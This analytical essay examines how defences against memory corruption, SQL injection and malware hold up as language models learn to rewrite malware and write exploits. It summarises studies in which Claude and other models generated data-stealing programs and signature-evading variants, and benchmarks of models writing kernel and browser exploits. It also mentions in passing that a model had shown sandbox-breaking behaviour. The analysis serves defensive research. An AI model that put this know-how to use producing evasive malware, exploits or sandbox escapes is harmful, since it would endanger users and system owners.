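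Each of these four defences blocks one way of exploiting the faulty write but doesn't correct the write itself, so attackers were free to look for another way. *Proconda* (2019) explains that early defences took this approach because they aimed for modest guarantees that would barely slow programs down. It adds that only complete memory safety stops every memory-corruption exploit.

Old techniques also still work wherever nobody has switched the defences on. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) analyses malicious image files from 2024 and 2025 that targeted Samsung phones. Samsung's image library had no control-flow integrity, so the attackers could use a technique closely related to return-oriented programming. Address randomisation was the only real obstacle, and a single flaw gave them access to every photo and video on the phone.

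### Writing new code in safer languages

Memory-safe languages prevent the faulty write itself. Java checks each array access as the program runs, and Rust's compiler also rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. Google has written a growing share of Android's new code in such languages, especially Rust, while leaving much of the old C and C++ in place.

Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022 (ThreatDown) and to fewer than 50 by 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over six years. Vander Stoep (2025), a Google engineer, reports that it fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. Google published that figure about two months before the end of the year but expected it to change little. The improvement came quickly because new code tends to contain the most flaws, while people gradually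 find and fix those in older code.

Google's Rust code has about a thousandth as many memory-safety vulnerabilities per line as its C and C++ code. Some remain because Rust lets programmers turn off certain checks in marked sections. Google rolled back Rust changes a quarter as often as C and C++ changes and spent 25% less time reviewing them. The Rust changes may have been easier, but if the comparison is fair, this class-level defence adds little or no work for new code. Rewriting old code would take far more work.

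The Android figures are also a rough test of whether other flaws replaced memory errors. If the counts and percentages cover the same vulnerabilities, Android had about 70 flaws of other kinds in 2019 and up to about 160 in 2024. The total would then have fallen by only about 30%, although memory-safety flaws fell by more than three-quarters. The increase in other flaws may only reflect researchers searching harder for them once memory errors became scarce. The figures also count reported flaws, and attackers used very few of these.

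### Moving to another component

In 2022 Google introduced MiraclePtr to protect its Chrome browser against use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. About half of Chrome's known exploitable bugs were of this type. Attackers still used eight zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to the maker when attackers use them) in Chrome in 2023, just one fewer than the year before, according to Stone, Semrau and Sadowski. For the first time since Google began seeing zero-day attacks on Chrome, none was a use-after-free. Across browsers, attackers moved to the JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages, and to third-party code.

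MiraclePtr didn't eliminate use-after-free exploits either. The Hacker News' *New Chrome Zero-Day (CVE-2026-2441) Under Active Attack* (2026) reports that attackers exploited a use-after-free in Chrome's page-styling code in February 2026. Help Net Security's *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (2026) reports that Google had patched seven exploited Chrome zero-days that year by early September. The latest was an out-of-bounds write in the JavaScript engine. The number of exploited Chrome zero-days has therefore hardly changed since 2023, although attackers now have to get past more defences to use each one.

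In 2019, three-quarters of the zero-days that attackers used against Windows were in Win32k, a component that handles windows and graphics. Microsoft then restricted access to it, and by 2021 its share had fallen to a fifth. Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, had expected this decline because most of the 2019 attacks worked only on older versions of Windows that were going out of use. The ten Windows zero-days of 2021 were spread over seven components, so attackers now have to study several components instead of specialising in one.

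Attackers have also moved to other products. Software and devices for businesses accounted for 11.8% of the zero-days that Google tracked in 2019 and 48% in 2025, while browsers fell below 10%. Charrier and colleagues see the browser figure as a sign that the defences work, but they also think attackers have become better at hiding. Attackers often don't need to corrupt memory in business products, because many of these products have basic faults in how they check input and permissions. SQL injection, for example, is still common in appliances with a web interface.

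### Why SQL injection persists

Parameterised queries, used correctly, have protected programs against SQL injection for two decades. But so many programs were written without them that attackers did not need to replace SQL injection.

A few companies and volunteer projects make the major operating systems, and when they switch on defences against memory corruption by default, such as non-executable memory or address randomisation, nearly every program on those systems benefits. By contrast, every programmer who writes a database query, in every product, has to use parameterised queries. If a product contains 5,000 queries and programmers write 99.9% of them safely, five are still vulnerable, and an attacker needs only one of them.

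The cost of converting queries also falls on the software maker, while its customers suffer most from the attacks because they lose their data. CISA and the FBI say that customers and the country bear the burden of these business decisions. The agencies want makers to use libraries in which the safe kind of query is the default, and to check for unsafe queries whenever a programmer submits a change. Both measures replace thousands of individual decisions with one decision by the company, which is also how Google could change the language of Android's new code. The agencies also want customers to ask suppliers whether they have reviewed their code for the flaw.

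### How often human attackers needed something new

Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, began publishing annual reviews of zero-days that attackers had used, and Google's threat-intelligence staff later took over the reviews. The reviews call a flaw a variant if it is closely related to one already reported. AI-made variants of an attack are different, because they may all exploit exactly the same flaw.

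*A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) reports that 6 of that year's 24 zero-days (25%) were variants in this sense. Some required changing only a line or two of code from the earlier attack. One group used the same method to exploit four very similar flaws in Internet Explorer within about two years. The original demonstration of the second flaw still worked after Microsoft's patch.

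The share was higher in 2022, when 17 of 41 zero-days (41%) were variants, according to Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023). Eight of them were close relatives of zero-days that attackers had used in 2020 or 2021. Stone (2022) describes a flaw in the Safari browser that attackers exploited in 2022. Apple had fixed it in 2013 but accidentally reintroduced it in 2016.

The other 59% were not necessarily new in any deep sense. In the review of 2021, Stone looked for novelty in 58 zero-days and found it in only 2, or about 3%. Of the 58, 39 were memory-corruption flaws, mostly of familiar types, including 17 use-after-frees. Both novel zero-days came from FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones, so the 3% figure depends on a single team's work. The first flaw in that attack was an arithmetic overflow, a lasting type of weakness known for decades, in code that reads a compressed image format.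 The attackers exploited it with a new technique, building a small simulated computer out of more than 70,000 of the format's own drawing commands. The second exploit escaped from the phone's protective sandbox using only logic errors, without corrupting memory.

Most human attackers, even those with the skill or money to use zero-days, therefore reused known types of flaw and known techniques. Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, says there are many variants because attackers take the easiest route that vendors leave open. An AI system that finds only new instances of known types of flaw would be doing what these attackers usually do, and could still cause great harm.

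The variant counts also reflect how well vendors repair flaws. Vendors often block only the route that a particular attack took and leave other routes to the same flaw open, which is a per-instance defence. Stone (2022) estimated that better patching and testing could have prevented at least half of the zero-days in the first half of 2022. Google's possible reasons for the rise in the variant share from 25% to 41% include less complete patches, more use of variants by attackers and better recognition of variants by defenders, so the rise is weak evidence that attackers became less inventive.

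Defenders may also miss the most original attacks. Stone asked whether the flaws all looked familiar because those were the ones defenders knew how to detect. Only 5 of the 58 exploits from 2021 were publicly available, so Stone could compare the flaws but say little about the techniques used in most of the other exploits. Defenders had found only two zero-days in messaging apps since mid-2014, although such apps are obvious targets for spies.

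Charrier and colleagues tracked 90 zero-days in 2025, of which about 35% involved memory safety. The share was 67% in Stone's smaller collection from 2021, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because Google's later reviews draw on more sources. The newer review gives no share of variants, so the 2022 figure is still the most recent. Charrier and colleagues also report that spyware vendors found new techniques for getting past recent defences on phones. All the browser sandbox escapes they examined went through the operating system or the device's hardware components, and none attacked the sandbox in general. One escape used a type of flaw that may be new to the public, but attackers had used the same route before.

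### The pace of human experts

The intervals in this history depended on a small number of specialists. Few people had the skill to build FORCEDENTRY, for example. The ten years between the first reuse of library functions and return-oriented programming may mean that the general technique was hard to discover, that few capable people were looking, or that attackers didn't need it while simpler methods worked. The dates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. If labour was the main limit, thousands of AI agents could shorten the interval a great deal. If attackers had no need of the technique, a widely adopted defence might have prompted a replacement sooner even without AI. Experiments in which models write exploits against these protections are a more direct test.

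A shorter interval between a defence's release and the discovery of a general replacement attack would mainly hurt defences that block one use of a flaw. Suppose such a defence takes three years to reach most users and attackers need ten years to find a replacement, so users get seven years of good protection. If AI cuts the search to four years and adoption still takes three, they get one year. Memory-safe code and parameterised queries are less exposed because they remove the flaw, although AI could still speed up the search for other kinds of flaws.

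Google's threat-intelligence group counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. Google's researchers suggest that most of the growth came from flaws that were already public, and that AI may be helping attackers turn patches and announcements into exploits. But zero-days still account for about three of the roughly seven additional exploited vulnerabilities a month. The figures don't show how many of these attacks used AI, or whether any relied on a new mechanism.

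## Experiments with malware rewritten by language models

Malware often does not need to exploit a vulnerability, because once someone runs it, it can read files and send them over the network with the same permissions as that person's other programs. Defenders therefore depend heavily on recognising malware, and attackers have spent decades making it harder to recognise. Language models can now rewrite malware for this purpose, and several research groups have measured how much the rewritten programs differ and what they still have in common.

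### Polymorphic and metamorphic malware

Byte signatures worked well against early viruses, which copied themselves exactly. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes how virus writers responded. They first encrypted the body of the virus with a different key for each copy. But every copy still carried the same short decryption routine, so scanners searched for that instead. Polymorphic viruses, in the strict sense, also carry a mutation engine that writes a new decryption routine for each copy. Some engines could produce billions of billions of billions of routines, but the decrypted virus was always the same.

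In the mid-1990s, antivirus companies began to use that constant body to detect viruses. Their scanners ran each suspicious file inside a simulated computer, let the virus decrypt itself and then searched the simulated memory for its signature. A single signature now covered every encrypted form of a virus, and according to Nachenberg, researchers could add a new polymorphic virus to the scanner in minutes or hours instead of days or months. But the scanner had to determine how long to run each file, and some viruses padded their decryption routines with useless instructions, which could make it stop too soon.

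Metamorphic malware rewrites its own code for each copy while still doing the same thing, so running it in a simulated computer reveals only another version rather than a constant body. By the time Ször and Ferrie published *Hunting for Metamorphic* (2001), simulation had made scanners much stronger against polymorphic viruses, and metamorphic ones were the next problem. In *Defeating polymorphism through code optimization*, Perriot proposed simplifying suspicious code with compiler techniques to remove much of the variation before the scanner looked for a match.

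File signatures fail against both polymorphic malware, which encrypts its code differently in each copy, and metamorphic malware, which rewrites its code. A language model that rewrites a program on request is in effect a metamorphic engine without predefined rules.

### What Cohen's proof leaves open

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can perfectly distinguish viruses from other programs. If a perfect detector existed, somebody could write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector labels it harmless. The detector would be wrong either way, because the program spreads if it is labeled harmless and infects nothing if it is labeled a virus.

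Cohen used a similar argument to prove that no program can always decide whether two versions of a virus are equivalent, so nobody can fully automate sorting variants into kinds. Chess and White published a further result in 2000. They constructed a virus that no algorithm can detect without error, even if the defender already has a copy of it. Tapiador's blog post *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) explains this result.

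These proofs reveal little about how well defenders can do in practice. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) explains that they show only that a detector which always gives an answer will be wrong about some programs. It could still be right about nearly all the programs people encounter. Antivirus companies already accept errors, and balance missed viruses against false alarms. Cohen also pointed out that for any virus there is a scheme that can detect it, and for any scheme there is a virus that can evade it. The practical questions are therefore how many variants each detection rule catches and how hard it is for an attacker to escape the rule.

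### Two hundred programs with one purpose

Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026), in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 write the same data-stealing program 200 times. The program was in Lua, a small scripting language, and had one part to find the files, one to encrypt them, one to send them to a server and a fourth to join the other three together. A second copy of the model wrote tests for the first three parts, and an ordinary script checked that the complete program delivered the right files to a mock server on the same machine. The model repaired any code that failed, so all 200 finished programs worked.

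For half of the programs, the model received only a description of what each part had to do. For the other half, it also received a summary of the choices in earlier versions and an instruction to differ from them. The researchers listed the features to vary, such as the encryption algorithm or the way of searching folders, because in early trials the model had often produced broken ciphers when simply asked for something new.

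The experiments used two measures to compare the programs. Tree edit distance measures differences in structure. It represents each program as a tree of statements and expressions, counts the fewest nodes to add, delete or relabel to turn one tree into the other, and divides that count by the number of nodes in the larger tree. A distance of 0.38 means 38 edits for every 100 nodes in the larger tree. Embedding distance is meant to measure differences in meaning. Another AI model turns each program into a list of numbers, and the distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists, so it is zero when the lists point in the same direction.

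| Part of the program | Mean tree distance, task only | Mean tree distance, told to differ | Mean embedding distance, task only | Mean embedding distance, told to differ | Signatures needed to catch all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.065 | 0.076 | at most 3 |
| Encrypting them | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.11 | at most 3 |
| Sending them | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 1 |
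| Joining the parts | 0.085 | 0.38 | 0.025 | 0.14 | 1 |

The model wrote noticeably different code each time for the first three parts, even when it was not asked to vary the code. Asking for variety had the largest effect on the joining part, which otherwise followed one template almost exactly.

Hortea and colleagues looked for signatures by searching for sequences of up to ten consecutive tokens, such as names and symbols, that many programs shared. They ignored sequences made up entirely of Lua's keywords, operators and library names, because these would also appear in harmless programs. For the sending and joining parts, one signature caught all 100 programs in each half of the experiment. The other two parts needed at most three signatures. Because every complete program contains all four parts, a scanner that checks all of a program's files would need only one signature.

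The encryption part shows most clearly how little the variety mattered to these signatures. When the model received only the task, 89 of its 100 ciphers were of one broad type, the Feistel network, in two main versions. Counting those two versions and the three rarer designs as separate kinds gives an effective number of about 2.3 at order 2. When told to vary the ciphers, the model gave each one its own design, which raises the effective number to 100, but the number of ten-token signatures needed to catch them all fell from three to two.

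Hortea and colleagues estimate that each program cost $0.41 to make in the first half and $0.73 in the half that the model was told to make different, assuming a discount for repeated prompt text. At list price, the figures are $0.44 and $1.16. The breakdown seems to cover only the 866 calls used to write code, not the 670 used to write tests, so the full cost was probably somewhat higher. At $0.73 each, an attacker could make 10,000 variants for $7,300. At the illustrative price of $50 per signature used earlier, a defender would spend $500,000 on one signature per variant, but only $150 on three signatures that cover them all.

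### Constants that the prompts required

Hortea and colleagues call this variety "wide but shallow" because the model changed the algorithms but not the connections between the parts. The phrase describes the 200 programs accurately, but they are weak evidence of what a model would do in other conditions.

The signatures matched the interfaces, such as the order of the program's arguments and the names of the functions through which its parts call one another. The prompts had specified these interfaces, although Hortea and colleagues attribute their consistency to the model, which they believe treats interfaces as fixed. A part with a different function name would have failed its tests, and the researchers did not ask the model to vary any interface. The programs generated from the task alone also shared a pause of 0.2 seconds between files and the same status messages, both of which the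 prompt had required.

An attacker would have no reason to keep these constants in the finished program. After testing, an ordinary script could rename the functions without a language model. Hortea and colleagues warn that a program written in one piece would have no internal interfaces for a signature to match, but they did not test such programs.

The signatures also came from the same programs used to count matches, so the counts are a best case. A stricter test would derive signatures from some of the programs and try them on the rest. It would also try them on a large collection of harmless Lua code to measure false alarms.

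Whatever the prompts required, all 200 programs did the same thing, and all of them relied on scripts on the victim's computer being allowed to read the files and contact an outside server. For a defender who can remove that permission, they are one kind of attack.

The clustering results can also be read in more than one way. A standard clustering program, which groups samples that have enough close neighbours, was run on both sets of distances. With tree distances, in three of the four parts, it failed to group 88% to 93% of the programs that the model was told to make different. With embedding distances, it found only one group in three of the four parts. Hortea and colleagues see the second result as a danger because the embeddings can't tell the variants apart. But a defender who wants to recognise a family of malware would want all its members in one group, as long as harmless programs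 fall outside it. The experiment can't show whether harmless programs would, because it compared the malicious programs only with one another.

### When broken code looks diverse

Hortea and colleagues also tried seven small models, with between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters, on the part that finds files. In 19,771 attempts, the five smallest produced no working code. The largest succeeded in 126 of 2,480 attempts, or 5.1%. It was a better mutation engine than Claude on the same task by both distance measures. Its 126 working programs had a mean tree distance of 0.45 and a mean embedding distance of 0.42, compared with 0.35 and 0.065 for Claude.

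In the code, the researchers found stray English text in the middle of files, calls to functions that do not exist and blocks that never closed. The programs were far apart because they were broken in different ways. The researchers still counted them as functional, which is puzzling because a Lua file with an unclosed block should not run at all, so the tests may have been looser for these models. A distance measure gives high scores to random damage, so it is informative about an attacker's options only if every program in the comparison works.

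The same caution applies to other studies. Akil, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLMalMorph*, used an open model with 22 billion parameters to rewrite the source code of ten Windows malware programs one function at a time, producing 618 variants. They uploaded these to VirusTotal, which scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. The share of engines that flagged the file fell by an average of 31 percentage points for a simple virus of 230 lines and by 10 to 15 points for four larger programs, but hardly changed for several others. Most engines still recognised most variants. For Dexter, which steals card data from shop tills, the average share fell from 83% to 72%.

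Many of the variants that were better at avoiding detection had also stopped working properly. The share that kept the original function ranged from 86% for one ransomware program to about 20% for another, Conti. Some of the fall in detection may therefore have come from damage to the malware. A person also had to repair the code before it would compile, which took almost 14 hours in total, or about 80 seconds per variant. Hortea's automated process needed no such repairs, but it wrote short scripts from scratch and did not have to preserve large existing programs.

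Detection seems to depend heavily on whether the malware has a known ancestor. In *MalGEN*, Saha and Shukla (2025) had several models generate samples, and on average only 4% to 7% of VirusTotal's engines flagged them. By comparison, 59% to 83% of engines flagged the originals of the ten programs that Akil and colleagues rewrote. The engines had probably encountered close relatives of those programs before, whereas they had less to match in newly generated code.

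Rewriting malware can make it harder to detect without breaking it, provided its behaviour is checked. In 2024, Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, used a language model to rewrite malicious JavaScript in small steps, such as renaming variables and adding unused code. After each step, a separate tool confirmed that the code still behaved the same way. Fewer antivirus engines flagged the rewritten code.

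*Next-Gen metamorphism* (Coppolino, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini with a traditional metamorphic engine called MetaMe. The language models' variants were more diverse in structure and evaded more signatures. The models also rewrote Alina, a real program that steals card data from shop tills, so that it evaded the existing rules and still worked. The study's detection rules were written in YARA, a common language for describing patterns in files, so the result applies to signatures and not to defences that monitor what a program does.

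### Watching what a program does

Behavioural detection looks at what a program does when it runs, not at how its code is written. *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware* (Roedig, Murphy and colleagues, 2026), a study from University College Cork, compared this approach with static rules. The researchers used the AI coding tool Cursor to write a short Linux script that packs up a folder and sends it to a server, and then to write YARA rules that caught the script. Next, Cursor wrote a version that evaded the rules, and added rules to catch that version too. After six rounds there were seven scripts, and each new one had evaded every rule written before it. The scripts disguised the folder's name in various ways and sent the data with different standard programs.

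But when the scripts ran, all seven read the same folder and connected to the same server. Two rules in Falco, a tool that monitors running programs on Linux, detected every one.

The comparison favours behavioural detection more than it should. The prompts fixed the folder, the server address and the port number, and the Falco rules looked for exactly these. A static rule could also have looked for the address and port, since both appear in plain text in the first and last scripts. The researchers also told Cursor to evade the static rules but not the behavioural ones. They acknowledge that a person would probably have written broader static rules than Cursor did.

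A real defender doesn't know the attacker's server in advance and so needs a more general rule, such as one that raises an alarm when an unfamiliar program reads sensitive files and then opens an outside connection. Falco judges each event separately, so the researchers had to link the two events themselves. This was easy because the events happened within a fraction of a second. Roedig and colleagues note that attackers could add delays, change the order of events or divide the work among several processes.

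A rule that detects malware by its behaviour can still miss some versions if it describes that behaviour too narrowly. When Hortea and colleagues told Claude to differ from earlier versions, about a third of its programs sent the data by UDP instead of TCP, the other main way of sending data over the internet. A rule that checked only for TCP connections would have missed them. Hortea and colleagues did not study behavioural detection, but every program had to read the chosen files and send them out to pass the final test, so a rule that checked for those two actions would have covered all 200.

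The other studies mostly assume that behaviour survives rewriting, so they can't show how often it does. Akil and colleagues, for example, counted a variant as working only if it made almost all of the original's calls to Windows in the same order. They would have counted a variant that did the same harm through different calls as a failure.

Behavioural detection is a class-level defence, since one rule can stop variants that nobody has seen, but it is less secure than parameterised queries, which don't depend on guessing what a user intends. Backup software, like some malware, reads private files and sends them elsewhere, so a general rule will raise false alarms. Cohen saw this problem in 1984 and added that an attacker who knows the alarm threshold can stay below it. He also argued that perfect detection by behaviour is impossible. Evans sees no theoretical reason why monitors that can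 interrupt a program as it acts could not be perfect, but thinks it is hard to define malicious behaviour without also forbidding useful behaviour. The definition is simple where a defender can list the few programs that may read a folder and block all others, though somebody has to keep the list up to date.

### The habits of the generating model

Rewritten malware can also carry traces of the model that rewrote it. *Tracing the bloodline of LLM-driven polymorphic malware* (Jeon, Lim and Hur, presented at the Virus Bulletin conference, October 2026) describes an automated system that rewrites, rebuilds and tests malware from the Mirai family, which takes over routers, cameras and similar devices. The system produced working variants 95% of the time. In a single run, it evaded 22 of 46 rules that identify a program's capabilities from its code. Variants from the same campaign no longer resembled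 one another enough for the usual methods to connect them.

Each language model left consistent patterns in how it divided a program into functions, and these patterns survived compilation into machine code. Jeon and colleagues used embeddings of individual functions to group samples by the model that had produced them. This supports the more hopeful reading of Hortea's clusters, that similar embeddings help a defender connect variants that look unrelated.

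Such fingerprints are more useful for linking malware samples to each other than for detecting malware. Programmers use the same models to write harmless software, which presumably carries the same patterns, so blocking everything with a model's fingerprint would block a lot of legitimate code. Samples from two unrelated criminals who use the same model could also be mistaken for the work of one.

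The three kinds of constant differ in how hard they are for an attacker to change. Renaming an interface takes almost no effort, so signatures like those in Hortea's experiment would probably stop working soon after attackers learned of them. Changing a model's habits may require only switching to a different model or rotating among several, and a defender would then have to learn the new patterns. Behaviour is the hardest to change, because a program that steals data has to read it and get it off the computer. Attackers can still choose another route or spread the theft over several days, and a defender who broadens a rule to catch these variations will interrupt more legitimate programs.

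## Experiments in which models write exploits

Exploit writing is a better test than malware rewriting of whether AI can find new mechanisms. A language model that rewrites malware starts with a program that already works, while an exploit writer has to turn a flaw, often one that only crashes the target, into control of the machine. Researchers had automated parts of exploit writing long before language models could help, but their systems could only attack in ways the designers had specified.

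### Exploits from formulas

*AEG* (Avgerinos, Cha et al., 2011) presented the first complete system that found a flaw in a program and wrote a working exploit for it. The system used symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of actual values. Suppose a program reads a number x and continues only if x is greater than 10, and later only if x is even. Symbolic execution follows the path through both checks and records both conditions. A constraint solver, which searches for values that satisfy a list of conditions, returns an input that takes this path, such as 12.

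AEG added two conditions of its own. Π_bug is true if an input makes the program break a safety rule, for example by writing outside a block of memory. Π_exploit is true if the attacker then gains control in a specified way. An exploit is any input ε for which both hold:

Π_bug(ε) ∧ Π_exploit(ε) = true

In one example, a Linux utility of about 3,400 lines copied a name without checking its length, and AEG produced a working exploit in less than a second. Across 14 open-source projects, AEG produced 16 exploits, two of them for previously unknown flaws.

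But Avgerinos and colleagues had to write Π_exploit themselves. In their experiments, it required the attacker's code to be in memory and the processor to jump to it. The solver could find the right bytes and addresses, but not a different way of taking control. If the conditions had no solution, AEG treated the flaw as unexploitable. They also left address randomisation and non-executable memory out of scope. Non-executable memory alone would have stopped every exploit that ran injected code.

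*Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, by Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, extended the approach to programs without source code. A later version of Mayhem won DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016, in which seven machines found flaws, repaired their own software and attacked their rivals without human help. The contest ran on a simplified operating system with only seven system calls. The machines could choose which flaws to attack, but people had again defined what counted as an exploit, because the organisers accepted only two kinds of proof that an attack had worked.

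Other researchers built generators for other templates, such as heap overflows or Linux kernel flaws. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls these systems "coach-built" because they were precise and effective but rarely worked on other types of flaw.

Existing solvers also can't handle some kinds of condition, such as "a class with these properties". *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in a Java library that an attacker can reach only by choosing the right kind of object at each of two points, from a dozen or so candidates each time. A language model can often avoid the problem by imitating how programmers normally call such a library. The paper's system exploited 53% of the flaws in a JavaScript benchmark, clearly more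 than earlier tools, and confirmed 146 zero-days. People still chose the types of flaw it looked for.

### Claude Mythos Preview against real software

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in addition to finding them. The browser test used flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. Mozilla had fixed them all in the next version. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Chen, Li and colleagues put the computing charges for those attempts at about $4,000. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control of the processor 29 more times.

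The test's target was a program that imitates part of Firefox without the browser's sandbox or other outer defences, so a real attacker would have needed more than these exploits. The figure of 181 counts successes, many of which may have exploited the same flaw in the same way, so it is good evidence of skill but almost no evidence of mechanism diversity.

A broader test covered about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. Each model had one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash it caused on a five-tier scale, from a simple crash to complete control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached the third tier once and went no higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the lowest two tiers and a handful in the next two. It took complete control of ten fully patched targets, which means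 fewer than 2% of its crashes led to full control.

Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known memory-corruption flaws in the Linux kernel from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 as exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Each exploit gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. One took less than a day and cost under $2,000. In a few cases the model referred to published accounts of how to exploit the flaw, so part of this result is recall.

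Mythos Preview also searched the kernel for new flaws. It found a number of flaws that let an attacker write outside the proper block of memory, many of which could be triggered over a network. After several thousand scans, it had not exploited any of them remotely, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layered defences. It succeeded only when it could already run programs on the machine as an ordinary user. In nearly a dozen of those cases, it combined two to four vulnerabilities.

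### Exploit benchmarks with and without defences

Two benchmarks published in May 2026 measured exploit writing more systematically. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome, together with the patch for each. The usual defences were on, including a sandbox that confines the memory a web page's code can reach. It divided exploitation into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's code, and checked each step automatically. The model had to succeed three times in a row with the memory arranged differently each time, so it couldn't copy an address from an earlier run.

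*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview used 18 of the 41 flaws to run its own code, or 21 counting runs in which the test software gave it reminders. None of the eight publicly available models managed this under the standard conditions, although OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so with one flaw using OpenAI's own coding tool. Most of the others could crash V8 but couldn't escape the sandbox.

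In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) asked models to write exploits for 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Each model had two hours per flaw, at first with the main defences off. Wang and colleagues then turned the defences on and re-ran the tasks that each model had solved.

| Model | Flaws exploited, defences off | Exploited again, defences on | Share lost |
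|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 94% |
| Four weaker models, added together | 38 | 0 | 100% |

Old defences such as address randomisation still stopped most of the exploits, but they stopped a smaller share for the stronger models. The table probably exaggerates the defences' effect, because Wang and colleagues re-ran only solved tasks, and a model that solves a task once may fail the next time even if nothing has changed. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of three tries on flaws it exploited at least once. Chance failures could therefore account for a sizeable part of the drop in successful exploits.

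Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exploited 91 of the same flaws, so capture-recapture puts the total number of exploitable flaws at 157 × 120/91, or about 207. With other models and six-hour runs, the number actually exploited reached 239, so the estimate was too low, as it was in the AI Cyber Challenge.

Models have improved since May. FireCompass, a security company, cites a table from Anthropic in which Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 34%. These scores probably average progress through the steps, because GPT-5.5 had fully exploited hardly any of the flaws. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* reports that Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4% of the time on the Firefox test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across the company's cyber tests.

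The results published with Mythos 5.2 in November measure how well it finds flaws, not how well it exploits them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that each round of work with Anthropic's models had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox, yet Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled its predecessor's results. These results show that models are quickly getting better at this, but they count flaws found, so a model could double its score without using any new techniques.

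### New chains of known steps

Carlini and colleagues describe exploit writing as mostly mechanical work that links well-understood steps. Mythos Preview used known techniques, such as return-oriented programming, but the specific vulnerabilities and the ways it combined them were new. They find little reassurance in this, because most people who write exploits don't invent techniques either. Google's reviews of zero-days support this last claim.

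The claim about known techniques is plausible but hard to check. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched in April, so Carlini and colleagues could describe only the simplest exploits, which are the least likely to contain anything new. Lee and Brumley provide better support. They read transcripts from several models and saw "technique-level recall", in which a model applies general methods from its training data to a new flaw much as a human expert would. Most of the defence bypasses that Wang and colleagues list also have a published precedent.

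One exploit in ExploitBench is harder to explain as recall. The publicly known exploits for a V8 flaw from 2023 worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time, using a plan that Lee and the author of an earlier exploit had discussed privately and dismissed as too complex. Lee knew of no public information on the technique, so the model probably worked it out itself. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, says that Mythos Preview often went further than experts had publicly demonstrated. The technique was new to the public, but it exploited an old flaw of a familiar class, and the patch that stopped the earlier exploits should stop this one too.

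Carlini and colleagues also argue that the number of vulnerability classes is limited. This is less reassuring for logic flaws, where the code allows something its designers didn't intend but doesn't misuse memory. Mythos Preview found several that let a stranger become an administrator without logging in. These flaws all belong to a known class, but each depends on what a particular program is supposed to permit. There is therefore no general repair comparable to memory-safe code or parameterised queries, and even a few classes can require many separate repairs.

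Most of the dispute, however, is about combinations. Suppose an attack on a kernel needs one flaw that reveals an address and another that lets the attacker write to memory. If the kernel has five flaws of the first kind and four of the second, an attacker can build 5 × 4 = 20 different chains. A report of 20 new exploit chains would be accurate, but the chains use only nine flaws, and repairing the four that allow writing stops all 20.

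If the defender repairs only one of the revealing flaws, four chains stop working and the attacker can switch to any of the other 16. If a model instead finds two more flaws of each kind before any repairs are made, the number of chains rises from 20 to 7 × 6 = 42, but the number of repairs needed to stop them all rises only from four to six. Counting chains therefore greatly overstates the defender's problem, and the overstatement grows as models find more flaws.

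New chains that share a known writing flaw don't count as new mechanisms for a defender who can repair that flaw, because one repair stops them all. But a defender may instead have repaired all five revealing flaws and rely on address randomisation to make the writing flaws useless. A chain that learns the address in some other way gets past that whole defence, so for this defender it is as serious as a new mechanism, even if every step in it is well known.

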